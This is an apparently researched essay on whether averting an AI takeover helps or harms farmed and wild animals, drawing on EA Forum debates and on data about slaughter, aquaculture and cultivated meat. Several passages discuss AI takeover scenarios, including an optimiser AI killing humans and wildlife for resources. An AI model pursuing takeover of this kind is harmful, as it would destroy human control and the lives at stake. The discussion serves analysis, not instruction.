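# AI safety's effect on animals: judging it negative or suspending judgment

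## The question and the possible answers

AI safety work is research and policy meant to lower existential risk from AI, the risk that AI systems kill all humans or permanently take control from them. It includes technical research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, methods for supervising systems that might not, and efforts to restrain the pace of AI development. It tries to avert an AI takeover, in which AI systems displace humans from control, whether or not any humans survive. The people who do this work mostly do it for the sake of humans. But humans farm enormous numbers of animals and reshape the habitats of wild ones, so keeping humans in control also greatly affects animals. Some people who have looked into the question think averting a takeover would benefit animals, some think it would harm them, and some think nobody can say.

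Two concepts from decision theory help make the disagreement precise. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is nearly sure it will rain. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 10% chance of a $50 prize has an expected value of $5, although the buyer gets either $50 or nothing.

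### The comparison

Suppose we could add up the welfare of every non-human animal that will live from now on. Good lives add to the total, lives with more suffering than pleasure subtract from it, and a future without animals contributes zero. *H* is the expected total if humans avert a takeover, and *T* is the expected total if they don't. The question is about the difference, *D* = *H* − *T*.

*D* does not depend on how animals fare today. It could be positive or negative whether they fare worse than today in both futures or better in both.

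At best, a single project lowers the probability of a takeover somewhat, say from *q* to *q* − *d*. Expected animal welfare then changes from (1 − *q*)*H* + *qT* to (1 − *q* + *d*)*H* + (*q* − *d*)*T*, a difference of *d* × *D*. Since *d* is positive, the project's effect on animals has the same sign as *D*, however small the project. This holds only insofar as the project affects animals by changing the risk of takeover. Some safety work might also change what a human-controlled world is like, for instance by training AI systems to respect the preferences of whoever they affect, and that work needs to be judged separately.

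"Animals" here excludes digital minds, meaning future AI systems or simulated beings with a welfare of their own. This follows Jim Buhler, who writes about animals and deep uncertainty and posed the question in roughly this form in March 2026. He groups digital minds with humans to set aside futures in which averting a takeover helps biological humans but harms digital ones. This could be a large omission. Jo_, a commenter in Toby Tremlett's discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (2026), expects digital minds to make up most of the beings whose welfare is at stake, and gives this as one reason not to draw conclusions about AI safety work from its effect on animals. Showing that AI safety work is bad for animals would therefore not be enough to show that it is bad overall.

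### Good, bad, neutral, agnostic

Averting a takeover is good for animals if *D* is positive and bad for them if *D* is negative. The negative verdict is the judgment that *D* is negative. *D* could also be exactly zero, but only if a takeover left animals' lives unchanged or its gains and losses for them cancelled exactly, and it is hard to see why anyone would expect either.

Agnostics decline to call *D* positive, negative or zero because they think the available reasons don't settle it. Agnosticism is a view about the evidence, and a person can reach it after years of study.

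Agnosticism is different from neutrality and from a credence of 50%, though the three are easy to confuse. Buhler illustrated the difference in a forum comment. Suppose a friend who buys and resells things offers you $20 if you agree to share her gains or losses for the month. Your share could be anything from a loss of $1000 to a gain of $1000, and you have no idea how her business does. Alternatively, she will give you $1 unconditionally. You want as much money as possible and don't mind risk. Buhler writes the expected value of the share in her business as "EV = ???", with no number assigned, and says explicitly that it isn't zero.

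If you had seen ten years of her accounts, and the gains and losses averaged out to zero, the share would have an expected value of zero. You would be neutral about it, and the $20 offer would be better than the $1 offer by $19. Without the accounts, the share's expected value could be −$300 or +$300 for all you know, and $20 is too little to settle the choice. You can therefore tell the two attitudes apart by adding a small bonus to one side. Someone who was neutral will now have a preference, while an agnostic may be as stuck as before.

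A 50% credence that she will end the month in profit is different again, because it is as definite a degree of belief as 30% or 80%. Anyone who holds it should take a bet that pays $11 if she profits and costs $10 otherwise. A 50% credence also doesn't make the share worth zero. If a good month brings you $1000 and a bad one costs you $200, the share's expected value is 0.5 × 1000 − 0.5 × 200, or $400.

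A person could be 50% confident that averting an AI takeover helps animals and still judge its effect on them negative, because the losses, if they came, would be larger than the gains. MaxReith, another commenter in Tremlett's thread, reasoned similarly about advanced AI in general. He put 50/50 odds on whether farmed or wild animals matter more, and 50/50 on the good and bad scenarios for each. His result was slightly negative because in one of the bad scenarios humans carry wild animals to other planets and multiply their suffering by many orders of magnitude. An agnostic has no single probability to use in this kind of calculation, though some philosophers would give her a range of probabilities instead.

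### Where the question came from

Buhler's essay developed alongside a debate on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. On 2 March 2026, in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) asked users to help refine a statement for a week of debate. The draft statement was that a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings.

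Buhler suggested a plainer statement: "AI safety work that helps humans also helps other animals, to some extent." People who must choose between causes don't know how to weigh an animal's welfare against a human's, or how many animals and humans there will be. If AI safety work helped both, they could support it without answering either question. He calls this "cross-species robustness" in the title of his essay. He also objected to a draft about whether future AI would *value* animal welfare, because he thought the outcome for the animals was what mattered. In his view, farmed animals are worse off than ever even though people value animal welfare more than ever.

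Tremlett replied that Buhler's formula seemed to work really well, but the vote was on a different statement: "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Tremlett deliberately left the term undefined, expecting people to disagree about it. According to EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), the debate ran from 23 to 29 March, and Buhler posted *AI Safety and Cross-Species Robustness* on the 24th.

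In the essay, Buhler argues against the answer "good". He reasons that animal farming depends on humans being in charge, so averting a takeover leads to more of it, even if humans eventually give it up. Assuming that farmed animals' lives are mostly bad, the additional farming is a harm. Averting a takeover can therefore be good for animals overall only if it helps wild animals, and by enough to outweigh that harm. Buhler argues that nobody is entitled to presume either. He also thinks it plausible that most AI safety work affects the world chiefly through existential risk, in which case the conclusion also applies to AI safety work in general.

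The essay takes no position on whether the right answer is "bad" or "agnostic", though he says he argues for agnosticism elsewhere.

The logic requires stopping there, even if it may look timid, because a reason against believing a claim need not be a reason for believing its opposite. If someone tells you that the friend with the resale business must be doing well because she has just bought a new car, and you then find out that the car is her sister's, you lose a reason to expect a profit without gaining one to expect a loss. To expect a loss, you would need separate evidence, such as an overdraft notice.

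In most of what he says about wild animals, Buhler tries to show that the arguments that humans will make them better off rest on unsupported assumptions. If he succeeds, he removes those reasons for optimism without giving a reason to expect harm. His point about farming, however, is a direct reason to expect harm. The essay therefore leaves the negative verdict open, and anyone who suspends judgment still has to explain why a loss that looks fairly certain doesn't settle the question.

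Kevin Xia's comment in the thread contains both sorts of reason. He wrote that he was very uncertain, mainly because he didn't see why AGI would be good for animals, and added that his strong default was that technological progress has largely been bad for them. The first reason supports only suspending judgment. He leans towards "bad" because of the historical record, and how much weight that record deserves depends on how much a future with advanced AI will resemble the past.

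### The vote

Users voted by dragging an icon along a slider between "disagree" and "agree". The forum published the final vote as a picture, without percentages. Steven Rouk, a commenter, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side, clusters of votes around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", and a large gap around "mostly agree".

Buhler voted 0% agree, the lowest the slider allows, but he didn't mean that AGI would go badly for animals. He explained in the thread that he confidently disagreed that people should *believe* it would go well, and that he didn't think they should believe the opposite either. He wrote that many considerations could flip the answer, that any assessment probably misses some of them, and that weighing the rest takes judgment calls that he sees little reason to think do better than chance.

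Simon Eckerström Liedholm's post for the same week defends a 30% credence that AGI going well for humans would mean its going well for animals, according to the summary in *Best of*, the forum's selection of five posts. That credence commits him to thinking a good outcome for animals less likely than not. Buhler's 0% would be more pessimistic if it were a credence, but it isn't one, and he makes no such commitment. *Best of* presents his essay as an example of equipollence, the sceptics' skill of balancing arguments so well that the reader is moved in neither direction.

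People with precise credences had trouble with the slider too. The announcement had included the word "probably" in the statement, and Michael Dickens pointed out that the poll defined it as a 70% chance. His own credence was about 70%, so he asked whether he should vote in the exact middle.

### Why the debated statement is a different claim

The claim that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans concerns only the future in which humans stay in control. Judging whether averting a takeover helps animals requires comparing that future with the one after a takeover. Suppose animal welfare is −50 if humans stay in control and −80 after a takeover. The claim is then false, because the future under humans is bad for animals, but averting the takeover leaves them 30 units better off. If the figures are instead +20 and +60, things go well for animals under human control, but averting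 the takeover leaves them 40 units worse off.

To tell whether averting an AI takeover makes a good outcome for animals more likely, we need to compare the chance of a good outcome with and without a takeover. Liedholm's 30% is only the chance without one. If the chance after a takeover is 10%, averting the takeover makes a good outcome more likely, but if it is 60%, averting it makes a good outcome less likely.

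Many commenters chose their own baseline. Federica Monte considered "better than the status quo", a standard so low for animals on factory farms that slightly less cramped cages might meet it. Tristan Katz compared AGI with a world that carries on much as it does today, in which people gradually come to care more about animals. MaxReith listed the replacement of farmed animals by cultivated meat as an upside. Buhler objected that it was only the absence of a downside, because he was comparing it with a takeover that would probably end farming anyway. The two disagreed about the baseline, and could have done so even if they had agreed on every forecast.

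"Goes well for humans" could also be read in different ways. Camille, another commenter, took it to mean mostly worlds in which AGI follows what people would want after ideal reflection, and held that this logically requires caring about animals. On that reading, the statement is close to true by definition. But humans can avert a takeover without coming close to ideal reflection, and in that case nothing guarantees that animals will be cared about.

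Peter Wildeford, also in the thread, distinguished causal and evidential readings of the statement. On the causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. On the evidential reading, you assume that things have gone well for humans, by any means, and ask how animals are doing. He suspected that animals would fare better on the evidential reading, since a rich and increasingly digital or spacefaring society would probably have little economic use for factory farms. On the causal reading, he expected AI to take on the human values of about 2025, and the fate of animals to depend on how those values evolved. The causal reading is closer to the question about AI safety work, because it concerns what such work brings about. But the comparison also requires knowing how animals would live, if they lived at all, after a takeover, which the causal reading doesn't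 cover.

The lean towards "disagree" therefore provides very little evidence about *D*. Someone could vote against the statement and consistently hold that averting a takeover is good for animals, that it is bad for them, or, like Buhler, that we don't have enough basis to judge.

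## What averting an AI takeover does to farmed animals

Buhler's case against calling AI safety good for animals starts from the farming that continues if humans stay in control, which is the best single reason for the negative verdict. Humans farm animals because they want meat, milk and eggs and have the power to get them. An AI takeover would end that power and probably the farming too. Averting a takeover therefore adds whatever suffering farmed animals experience until humans stop farming them.

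The argument requires only that farming end later under humans than it would have ended after a takeover. Someone who expects humans to abolish factory farms in 2060 can still accept it, because a takeover in 2035 would have ended them 25 years earlier. Optimism about human values reduces the expected harm but doesn't eliminate it, because it only shortens the expected delay.

### The meat-eater problem

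Effective altruists call a smaller version of this argument the meat-eater problem. It applies to charities that save human lives. Someone saved from malaria will go on to eat meat, so the charity also causes some animal farming, and a donor who cares about animals has to subtract that harm from the good done. Worldwide, humans slaughter about 11 land animals per person per year. At that rate, someone who lives another 60 years accounts for about 650 animals, though people in the poorest countries eat much less meat than average.

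A takeover that kills everyone would remove all the meat-eaters at once, so one reply to the original argument doesn't apply here. That reply is that saving lives may barely raise the population, since parents tend to have fewer children when fewer of their children die.

### How many animals, for how many years

Humans slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens, followed by ducks at 4.2 billion. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the count leaves out some deaths, including those of male chicks that the egg industry kills.

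Official statistics record fish by weight. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019*, combined the tonnages with estimates of individual fish's weight at slaughter. They calculated that farmers killed 124 billion finfish in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), about nine times as many as in 1990. Their figure excludes shrimp, as well as fish that die during rearing.

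There is no comparable official number for insects. The FAO categories listed in Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* include beehives and silkworm cocoons, but not the crickets, mealworms or fly larvae farmed for food and feed.

If farming involves *N* animals a year, each with an average net suffering of *s*, and lasts *n* years longer under humans than it would after a takeover, the added harm is *n* × *N* × *s*. If *N* is growing, the harm grows faster than *n*. In the table, "growing" means that the 1.85% increase repeats every year. This illustrates compounding and is not a forecast.

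| Extra years of farming | Land animals, constant numbers | Land animals, growing | Land animals and finfish, constant numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 50 | 4.4 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 100 | 8.8 trillion | 25 trillion | 21 trillion |

### Could farming survive a takeover?

Buhler thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely to preserve farming to such an extent that farmed animals would be worse off than under humans. An AI system with almost any goal has reason to acquire energy and computing power, but only an unusual goal would give it reason to keep chickens.

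The argument that an AI takeover would end animal farming is convincing if everyone dies, but less so if humans survive. Displaced humans might still want meat, and a system willing to leave them some land might also leave them their farms. A commenter on *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* expects humans and other animals to survive or vanish together once superintelligent systems are in charge, because humans have more in common with cats than with such systems.

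Even if a takeover is unlikely to preserve farming, averting it could still reduce farmed suffering. Suppose humans would end farming within 50 years, and a takeover has a 1% chance of preserving it for 10,000 years and otherwise ends it at once. Farming then lasts 100 years in expectation after a takeover, so averting the takeover reduces farmed suffering. But anyone who takes that 1% seriously should also allow some chance that humans in control keep farming for 10,000 years, and that chance is surely larger, since humans want the meat. The premise that averting a takeover increases farmed suffering therefore holds up, but it depends on comparing two remote possibilities as well as on the fact that AI systems don't eat.

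### Are the animals' lives bad?

Whether farmed animals' lives are good or bad overall depends mostly on chickens and fish. Beef cattle that spend most of their time on pasture may well have decent lives, but they are few in comparison.

We know much less about fish than about chickens. Chickens farmed for meat are a single species, whereas farmed fish span hundreds of species with different environments and needs, and the review *From Land to Water* concludes that we are far from understanding what each requires. This uncertainty could change whether the total is negative or positive. If 88 billion land animals have an average welfare of −5 and 124 billion fish have an average of +1, the total is −316 billion. If the fish average +4 instead, the total is +56 billion. Deaths during rearing, which Mood and colleagues leave out of their count, are one reason to doubt that farmed fish are doing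 nearly that well.

Some people doubt that these animals experience anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is highly confident that animals have no moral standing, because he thinks that experience requires a capacity to represent oneself and that most animals lack it. Few people share this theory, but if it is right, farmed animals' lives add nothing good or bad to the total.

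A more serious threat to the premise is that farming might improve. Factory farms treat animals badly because treating them well costs money, and *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* suggests that AI could make society so rich that the cost becomes trivial. Farmed animals might then have lives worth living, and each further year of farming would benefit them. For averting a takeover to be good for farmed animals overall, the good years would have to outweigh the bad ones. If we score their welfare at −10 a year for 30 more years of factory farming and +2 a year under humane farming afterwards, the humane period would have to last more than 150 years, which isn't absurd. But the same post observes that people already neglect improvements that cost next to nothing, so wealth alone may not be enough.

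### Would advanced AI end farming soon?

Much of the optimism about farmed animals depends on cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that it would be surprising if the best way to make meat needed a brain capable of suffering, since brains use energy and add nothing to the meat. A newsletter from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy adds that animals' bodies limit how much more efficient AI can make factory farms, while there is far more room for AI to find new ways of making meat from cells.

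Hannah McKay (2026), in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, set out what else would have to happen. Humans or AIs have to prioritize cultivated meat. AGI has to solve the remaining scientific problems, such as growing whole cuts, and manufacturers have to produce the meat cheaply. They are starting from almost nothing. One analysis she cites estimates that making 0.3% of the world's projected meat output in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current bioreactor capacity. Regulators then have to approve the products country by country, and seven US states, Italy and Hungary have to lift their bans. Consumers have to want the products, and all of this has to happen soon enough to help animals.

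AGI seems most useful for the science and the engineering. McKay sees no obvious way for it to undo the farm lobby's influence, and if it helps cultivated-meat companies to persuade consumers, it will help conventional producers equally. To show how the obstacles compound, she multiplies a 95% chance that the science works, 85% for affordable manufacturing, 50% for faster regulators, 40% for weaker political opposition and 70% for consumer acceptance:

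0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.11

She says these are example numbers, not her forecast, and that treating the steps as independent is imperfect. Good science makes manufacturing easier, but successful manufacturing could provoke more political opposition.

Today's cultivated meat industry shows a similar split. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report from the research group Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) consider how AI could help the industry in the next five years if AGI doesn't arrive. They think it could help design cell lines and scale up production. They answer "lean no" on whether it could help with political bans and "unclear" on whether it could help with consumer acceptance. They also point out that conventional producers can use the same tools and have more data and capital to do so.

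The commenter who wrote the longest reply to McKay rejects her assumption that society stays recognisable. The commenter thinks that ASI (artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms every human) would follow soon after AGI and make regulators and political opposition irrelevant. Even AI that only matched the top 1% of humans, if copied without limit, would in the commenter's view push unemployment towards 100% and end government as we know it. The commenter also argues that assuming politics will stay the same because change is hard to forecast is itself a bad forecast. McKay accepts that most of her conclusions fail if ASI comes quickly, but she still thinks that institutions and tastes could persist for a while, for instance if people insist that humans make the final decisions.

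Another commenter expects large meat companies to support cultivated meat, because it might become cheaper than slaughtered meat and would free them from avian flu. He also objects to the multiplication, because bans can be reversed, so the obstacles don't all have to be overcome on the first attempt, and the long-run outcome is what matters. A third mentions protein from plants, fungi and bacteria, which could displace animal farming even if cultivated meat never does. Mike Wilson worries that if AGI solves climate change by other means, it will remove what he thinks is the most politically persuasive reason to replace farms.

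I think the reply about ASI is the strongest of these here, for a reason the exchange doesn't mention. An AI system able to take control from humanity would be far more capable than the AGI McKay has in mind. If safety researchers avert the takeover by making such a system do what people intend, the extra years of farming begin in a world that already has it, and the obstacles she describes may fall quickly. If governments instead avert the takeover by stopping AI development, those years begin in a world much like ours, with its bans and lobbies, and farming could continue for much longer. The harm to farmed animals may therefore depend a good deal on *how* humans avert the takeover.

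Forecasts vary accordingly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80% chance that someone develops cultivated meat and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farms, or 56% overall. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* keeps the 80% but lowers the chance of displacement to 40%, or 32% overall, because the technology that makes cultivated meat cheap would make slaughtered meat cheap too. If a year of slaughtered meat cost $10 and a year of cultivated meat cost $10.25, a millionaire would buy whichever she preferred, and only 13% of today's consumers say they would prefer cultivated. The post calls its estimate "vibesy" and assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. A commenter on the post reports that Matt Reardon, who works on AI safety, is 99% sure that advanced AI will end factory farming.

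Preferences can change. Bella (2026) notes in *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* that one obstacle has already shrunk, because the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved eating cultivated meat, with conditions, in May 2025.

The dispute is about *n*, how long animal farming would continue after advanced AI arrives. Nobody in it expects farming to end immediately, and even a small *n* leaves a harm.

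### When efficiency makes things worse

While farming lasts, AI could also increase the number of animals in it. Farmers already use cameras, microphones and wearable sensors to monitor animals for disease and adjust their feed. These systems can spare a chicken a good deal of pain, but they also make it cheaper to raise, and people buy more chicken when it is cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed something similar in 1865, when Britain was burning more coal than ever even though its steam engines had become far more efficient.

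Whether farmed animals are worse off overall depends on how much more meat people eat when prices fall and how much less each animal suffers. If lower prices lead people to eat 10% more chicken, and each chicken suffers 5% less, total suffering rises by about 4.5%, since 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. If each chicken suffers 20% less, the total falls by 12%. So better monitoring can harm farmed animals overall, but we would have to know how demand responds to say that it will.

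Historical evidence on whether cheap new meat replaces other meat is ambiguous. When industrial chicken became cheap in the 20th century, people ate it in addition to other meat, according to *Cultivating doubt*. A commenter there objects that chicken seems to have displaced some 40% of beef consumption, and that people can only eat so much. But this displacement would have done little to reduce the number of animals farmed, because one beef cow yields more meat than a hundred chickens. People could likewise eat cheap cultivated meat in addition to slaughtered meat. McKay worries that AGI will make people richer before they have got used to the alternatives, in which case they might buy more slaughtered meat and entrench animal farming.

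### Fish, shrimp and insects

Animal farming is most likely to grow in aquaculture. Wikifarmer's *Aquaculture now supplies most of the fish people eat* (2026), using FAO figures, reports that farms produced 103 million tonnes of aquatic animals in 2024, 53% of the world's output, and supplied more than 59% of the aquatic animals people ate. Buhler thinks fish, shrimp and insect farming could flourish even if people cared deeply about animal welfare.

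Shrimp and insects are small, so even a modest tonnage contains an enormous number of animals. A tonne of shrimp at 20 grams each is 50,000 animals, while a tonne of beef comes from a handful of cattle. Shrimp are also hard to undercut on price. Farmers need less than two kilograms of feed to produce a kilogram of shrimp, which weakens the argument that cultivated meat will eventually be cheaper because living animals waste feed on bones, movement and thought. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* concludes that cultivated shrimp may never be competitive. Cultivated meat could therefore replace a lot of beef while the most numerous farmed animals are still farmed. How bad that would be depends on whether and how much shrimp and insects suffer, which is even less certain than for fish.

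### Farming beyond Earth

If humans settle other planets and farm animals there, everything in the table above will be negligible by comparison. According to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, such farming is doubtful because animals are a cumbersome way to feed a colony and the colonists may be digital beings that don't eat.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *The resource-constraints argument for why aligned ASI wouldn't be bad for animals*, gives a more general reason. He assumes an ASI that serves human wishes without caring about animals. It would organise the resources of galaxies for human flourishing, and anything that used a large share of them would have to compete with everything else people want. Dickens doubts that people would devote much of the universe to nature reserves full of suffering wild animals, because although they like nature, they have usually given it up when they wanted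 the land for something else. He is not confident that the argument is decisive.

The argument from limited resources seems to me somewhat weaker when applied to farms. Humans build farms deliberately because they want meat, and they already devote a great deal of land to it. Limited resources would still favour a way of making meat that uses less matter and energy, provided people accept the substitute, which again raises the problem of taste. The argument also has little bearing on the first decades, when farms on Earth don't yet compete with uses of distant galaxies.

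Many people in AI safety find the scenario odd because they don't expect biological humans to matter much in the long run. One commenter on the factory-farm post says that most of those he talks to imagine some humans carrying on as the Amish do today, without being a major force. Another, who has worked on animal welfare for 12 years, thinks it more likely than not that biological humans won't exist in the far future. He still worries because he gives about a 15% chance that consciousness requires a biological body, in which case settlers might seed other planets with living humans, who might then want livestock. He thinks even a small probability of galaxy-scale farming is too large to ignore. A third commenter notes that humans also farm animals for fur, research and organs, and that ending the demand for meat wouldn't end those uses.

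### A secure sign and an insecure size

Averting an AI takeover almost certainly adds *some* farmed animal suffering, because farming will almost surely continue past the date on which a takeover would have ended it. It probably also lowers farmed animals' total welfare, though this is less certain. The second conclusion would not hold if humans went on to farm animals humanely for long enough, if a takeover were surprisingly likely to preserve factory farms, or if farmed fish turned out to be doing well.

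There are good reasons to expect a loss for farmed animals, but its size is uncertain. With a helpful superintelligence and willing consumers, the loss might be a few years of farming at today's numbers. If shrimp farming grows and bans on cultivated meat last a century, it could be many trillions of animals, and with farms on other planets there is no obvious upper limit. This report uses 10 units as a placeholder, so farmed animals contribute −10 to *D*. Wild animals could gain or lose far more.

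## What averting an AI takeover does to wild animals

Wild animals outnumber farmed ones so heavily that a slight change in their lives could outweigh everything that happens on farms. For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. But it is much harder to say whether averting a takeover would be good or bad for wild animals than for chickens.

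### A table of signs

If we assume for now that averting an AI takeover changes only the number of wild animals, and not how well each of them lives, then whether they gain or lose depends on three questions: whether wildlife would survive a takeover, whether humans who stay in control would enlarge or shrink wild populations compared with a planet left to itself, and whether wild animals' lives contain more good than bad.

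| After a takeover | Under human control | Wild lives good on balance | Wild lives bad on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife survives | Humans enlarge wild populations | Gain | Loss |
| Wildlife survives | Humans shrink wild populations | Loss | Gain |
| Wildlife dies out | Humans enlarge wild populations | Gain | Loss |
| Wildlife dies out | Humans shrink wild populations | Gain | Loss |

Suppose a planet would have 1000 wild animals if left to itself, and 900 if humans controlled it. Each life is worth −1 if wild lives are bad and +1 if they are good.

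If wildlife survives a takeover and wild lives are bad, total wild animal welfare is −900 under humans and −1000 after the takeover, so averting the takeover is a gain of 100. If wild lives are good, averting it is a loss of 100, because there are fewer wild animals under humans.

If a takeover wipes out wildlife, the wild-animal total afterwards is zero. If wild animals' lives are bad, averting the takeover is a loss of 900, because it preserves 900 lives that would have been better not lived. This combination most favours the negative verdict, since averting the takeover is then worse for both farmed and wild animals. If wild animals' lives are good, averting the takeover is a gain of 900.

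Two people who agree that wild animals' lives are bad and that humans shrink wild populations can still disagree about whether averting a takeover helps wild animals, because one expects the AI system to leave the oceans alone and the other doesn't.

### Would wildlife survive a takeover?

In *Poll* (May 2025), Jo_ asked EA Forum users whether the next existential catastrophe would probably wipe out all animal sentience on Earth. Michael Dickens replied that an AI that killed all humans would have about an 80% chance of also killing all sentient animals. He wrote that animals are less likely than humans to get in the AI's way, but that they too are made of atoms it could use.

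Another commenter, tylermjohn, thought the answer depended mainly on whether the AI would be a powerful optimiser, a system that uses every available resource to pursue its goal. Such a system would probably dismantle the Earth to build computers and would have no reason to spare the animals. A less thorough system might leave plenty of animals alive, especially in the deep sea. GavinRuneblade replied that even an optimiser would find the Moon and the asteroids easier to exploit than remote islands and ocean trenches. He doubted that every animal would die, but gave better than even odds that over 98% of animal sentience would be lost. For the table, that is close enough to extinction, because the surviving 2% would add little to the total.

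Not every takeover would kill people. Dickens lowered his estimate a little after another commenter reminded him of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose control but stay alive. He thought sentient animals would probably survive that. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* adds the possibility that an AI kills or disempowers humans and then fails to keep itself running, which would leave the planet wild. Someone who accepts Dickens's 80%, but thinks only three in four takeovers would kill all humans and that the rest would spare animals, would put the chance of losing wildlife at 60%.

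These are quick guesses from a comment thread. Jo_ had asked people who work on existential risk the same question in person, and their answers varied widely.

### Are wild lives good or bad?

In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to reproduce. An elephant has few calves and can raise most of them, but a cod spawns millions of eggs, so nearly all young cod must die early. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) cites the philosopher Oscar Horta, who speculated that Atlantic cod have bad lives on average because only about one hatchling in a million reaches adulthood. If dying as a hatchling involves 1 unit of suffering, the survivor needs a life worth about a million units to make up for its siblings' deaths. Most small animals reproduce in roughly this way, with many offspring and little care, and nearly all wild animals are small.

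This argument from infant mortality works only if the young can suffer when they die. Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on wild animals' welfare, lists the age at which animals become sentient as an open question. If most hatchlings die before they can feel anything, most of the million deaths add no suffering to the total.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argue that wild lives may be much better than this picture implies. Predators usually kill fast, because live prey can escape, and even slow kills take minutes. Prey may also feel less pain than we imagine. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. A zebra caught by a lion may be similarly numb.

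Browning and Veit also complain that when other writers describe the rest of an animal's life, they list hunger, parasites and fear but leave out the pleasures. Feelings probably evolved to guide behaviour, so an unpleasant feeling that drives an animal to act often has a pleasant counterpart that rewards it for acting. A hungry animal suffers until it finds food, and then it enjoys eating. Browning and Veit also don't believe that prey animals live in constant terror. Chronic stress weakens the immune system, so natural selection should tend to keep it rare.

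Browning and Veit's point about quick deaths is more convincing for deer than for cod. A deer that lives six years and takes 15 minutes to die spends about 1/200,000 of its life dying. A cod larva that starves on its second day may spend half its life dying. Browning and Veit acknowledge that long-lived animals have more chance to make up for a bad death, but they also dispute that having many short-lived offspring must involve a lot of suffering. Most wild animals are small and short-lived, so total wild animal welfare depends mostly on whether they are right about that.

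*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft philosophy paper, finds the arguments that wild animals have good lives weak. Browning and Veit reason from the role of feelings in guiding behaviour that pleasure roughly balances suffering or outweighs it. The paper starts from the same role but concludes that natural selection should favour creatures that suffer a lot, because punishment seems to change behaviour more effectively than reward does. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between these accounts without measuring what animals feel.

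Browning and Veit largely accept this case for suspending judgment. They claim only that it is plausible that wild animals have good lives, and they say that until scientists can measure welfare in the wild, the debate is just an exchange of intuitions that could go either way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think we know too little to judge the average wild life, though they expect the total to be negative on most views that give weight to welfare.

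You can lean towards one side and still suspend judgment, if the missing facts could easily reverse your leaning. We don't know which insects feel anything, from what age, or how strongly, and insects make up most of the count. People who agreed on all of that could still disagree about the moral question of how much pleasure makes up for an agonising death.

### Happy animals and lives worth living

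Buhler's case against presuming a benefit to wild animals covers four ways in which averting a takeover could bring one about.

Humans might deliberately create vast numbers of animals with good lives. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has invited classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain in the world as possible, to consider making other planets habitable for this purpose. Buhler knows of nobody who has argued that humans will do this. If future people want to create happy beings, he expects them to create humans or digital minds. This seems right, since someone free to design a happy mind would have little reason to start with an animal.

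The second route is to preserve lives worth living. If a takeover would wipe out wildlife, and wild animals have good lives, averting it saves something of enormous value to them. Browning and Veit come closest to defending the premise that wild animals have good lives, although they don't apply it to AI. Buhler objects that most people who write about the ethics of wild animals think those animals would be better off unborn. He considers it reasonable to question that view and suspend judgment, but not to assume that the animals' lives are worth living.

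His objection works against anyone who assumes wild animals have good lives, but an expected-value calculation still has to include that possibility. Someone who has a 40% credence that wild lives are good, and who expects a takeover to wipe out wildlife, has to count a 40% chance that averting the takeover would be a very large gain and a 60% chance that it would be a very large loss.

### Deliberate help

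Many people who hope that AI will be good for animals are thinking of the third route, where humans might use advanced technology to improve wild animals' lives. The table above leaves this out because it holds the quality of lives fixed. Wild Animal Initiative gives the modest example of contraception, which in some populations could reduce the number of young that die without changing the total population. Fewer animals would then have the worst lives, and the others would have more to eat.

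Buhler doubts that people will want to do this on a large scale. Even if they come to care about animals, he says, they may never care much about suffering that humans didn't cause. Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, cites surveys in which people express some concern for wild animals and support certain narrow interventions, but he doubts they would support reshaping ecosystems for the animals' sake. People care less about rats and flies than about more appealing animals, which flies far outnumber.

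Large interventions could also backfire. Much current work to help wildlife aims to increase its numbers, and Wild Animal Initiative points out that this harms a species whose members have bad lives on average. Successful help would also have to make up for the harm humans accidentally do to wild animals through pesticides, underwater noise and wildfires.

The worry about backfiring is much less serious if averting a takeover leaves humans with a superintelligence that does what they ask. Such a system could study an ecosystem in more detail than any biologist and test an intervention before anyone tried it. But it would help wild animals only if somebody asked it to or its makers had included those animals in the values they gave it.

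### What AI aligned with human aims would do for animals

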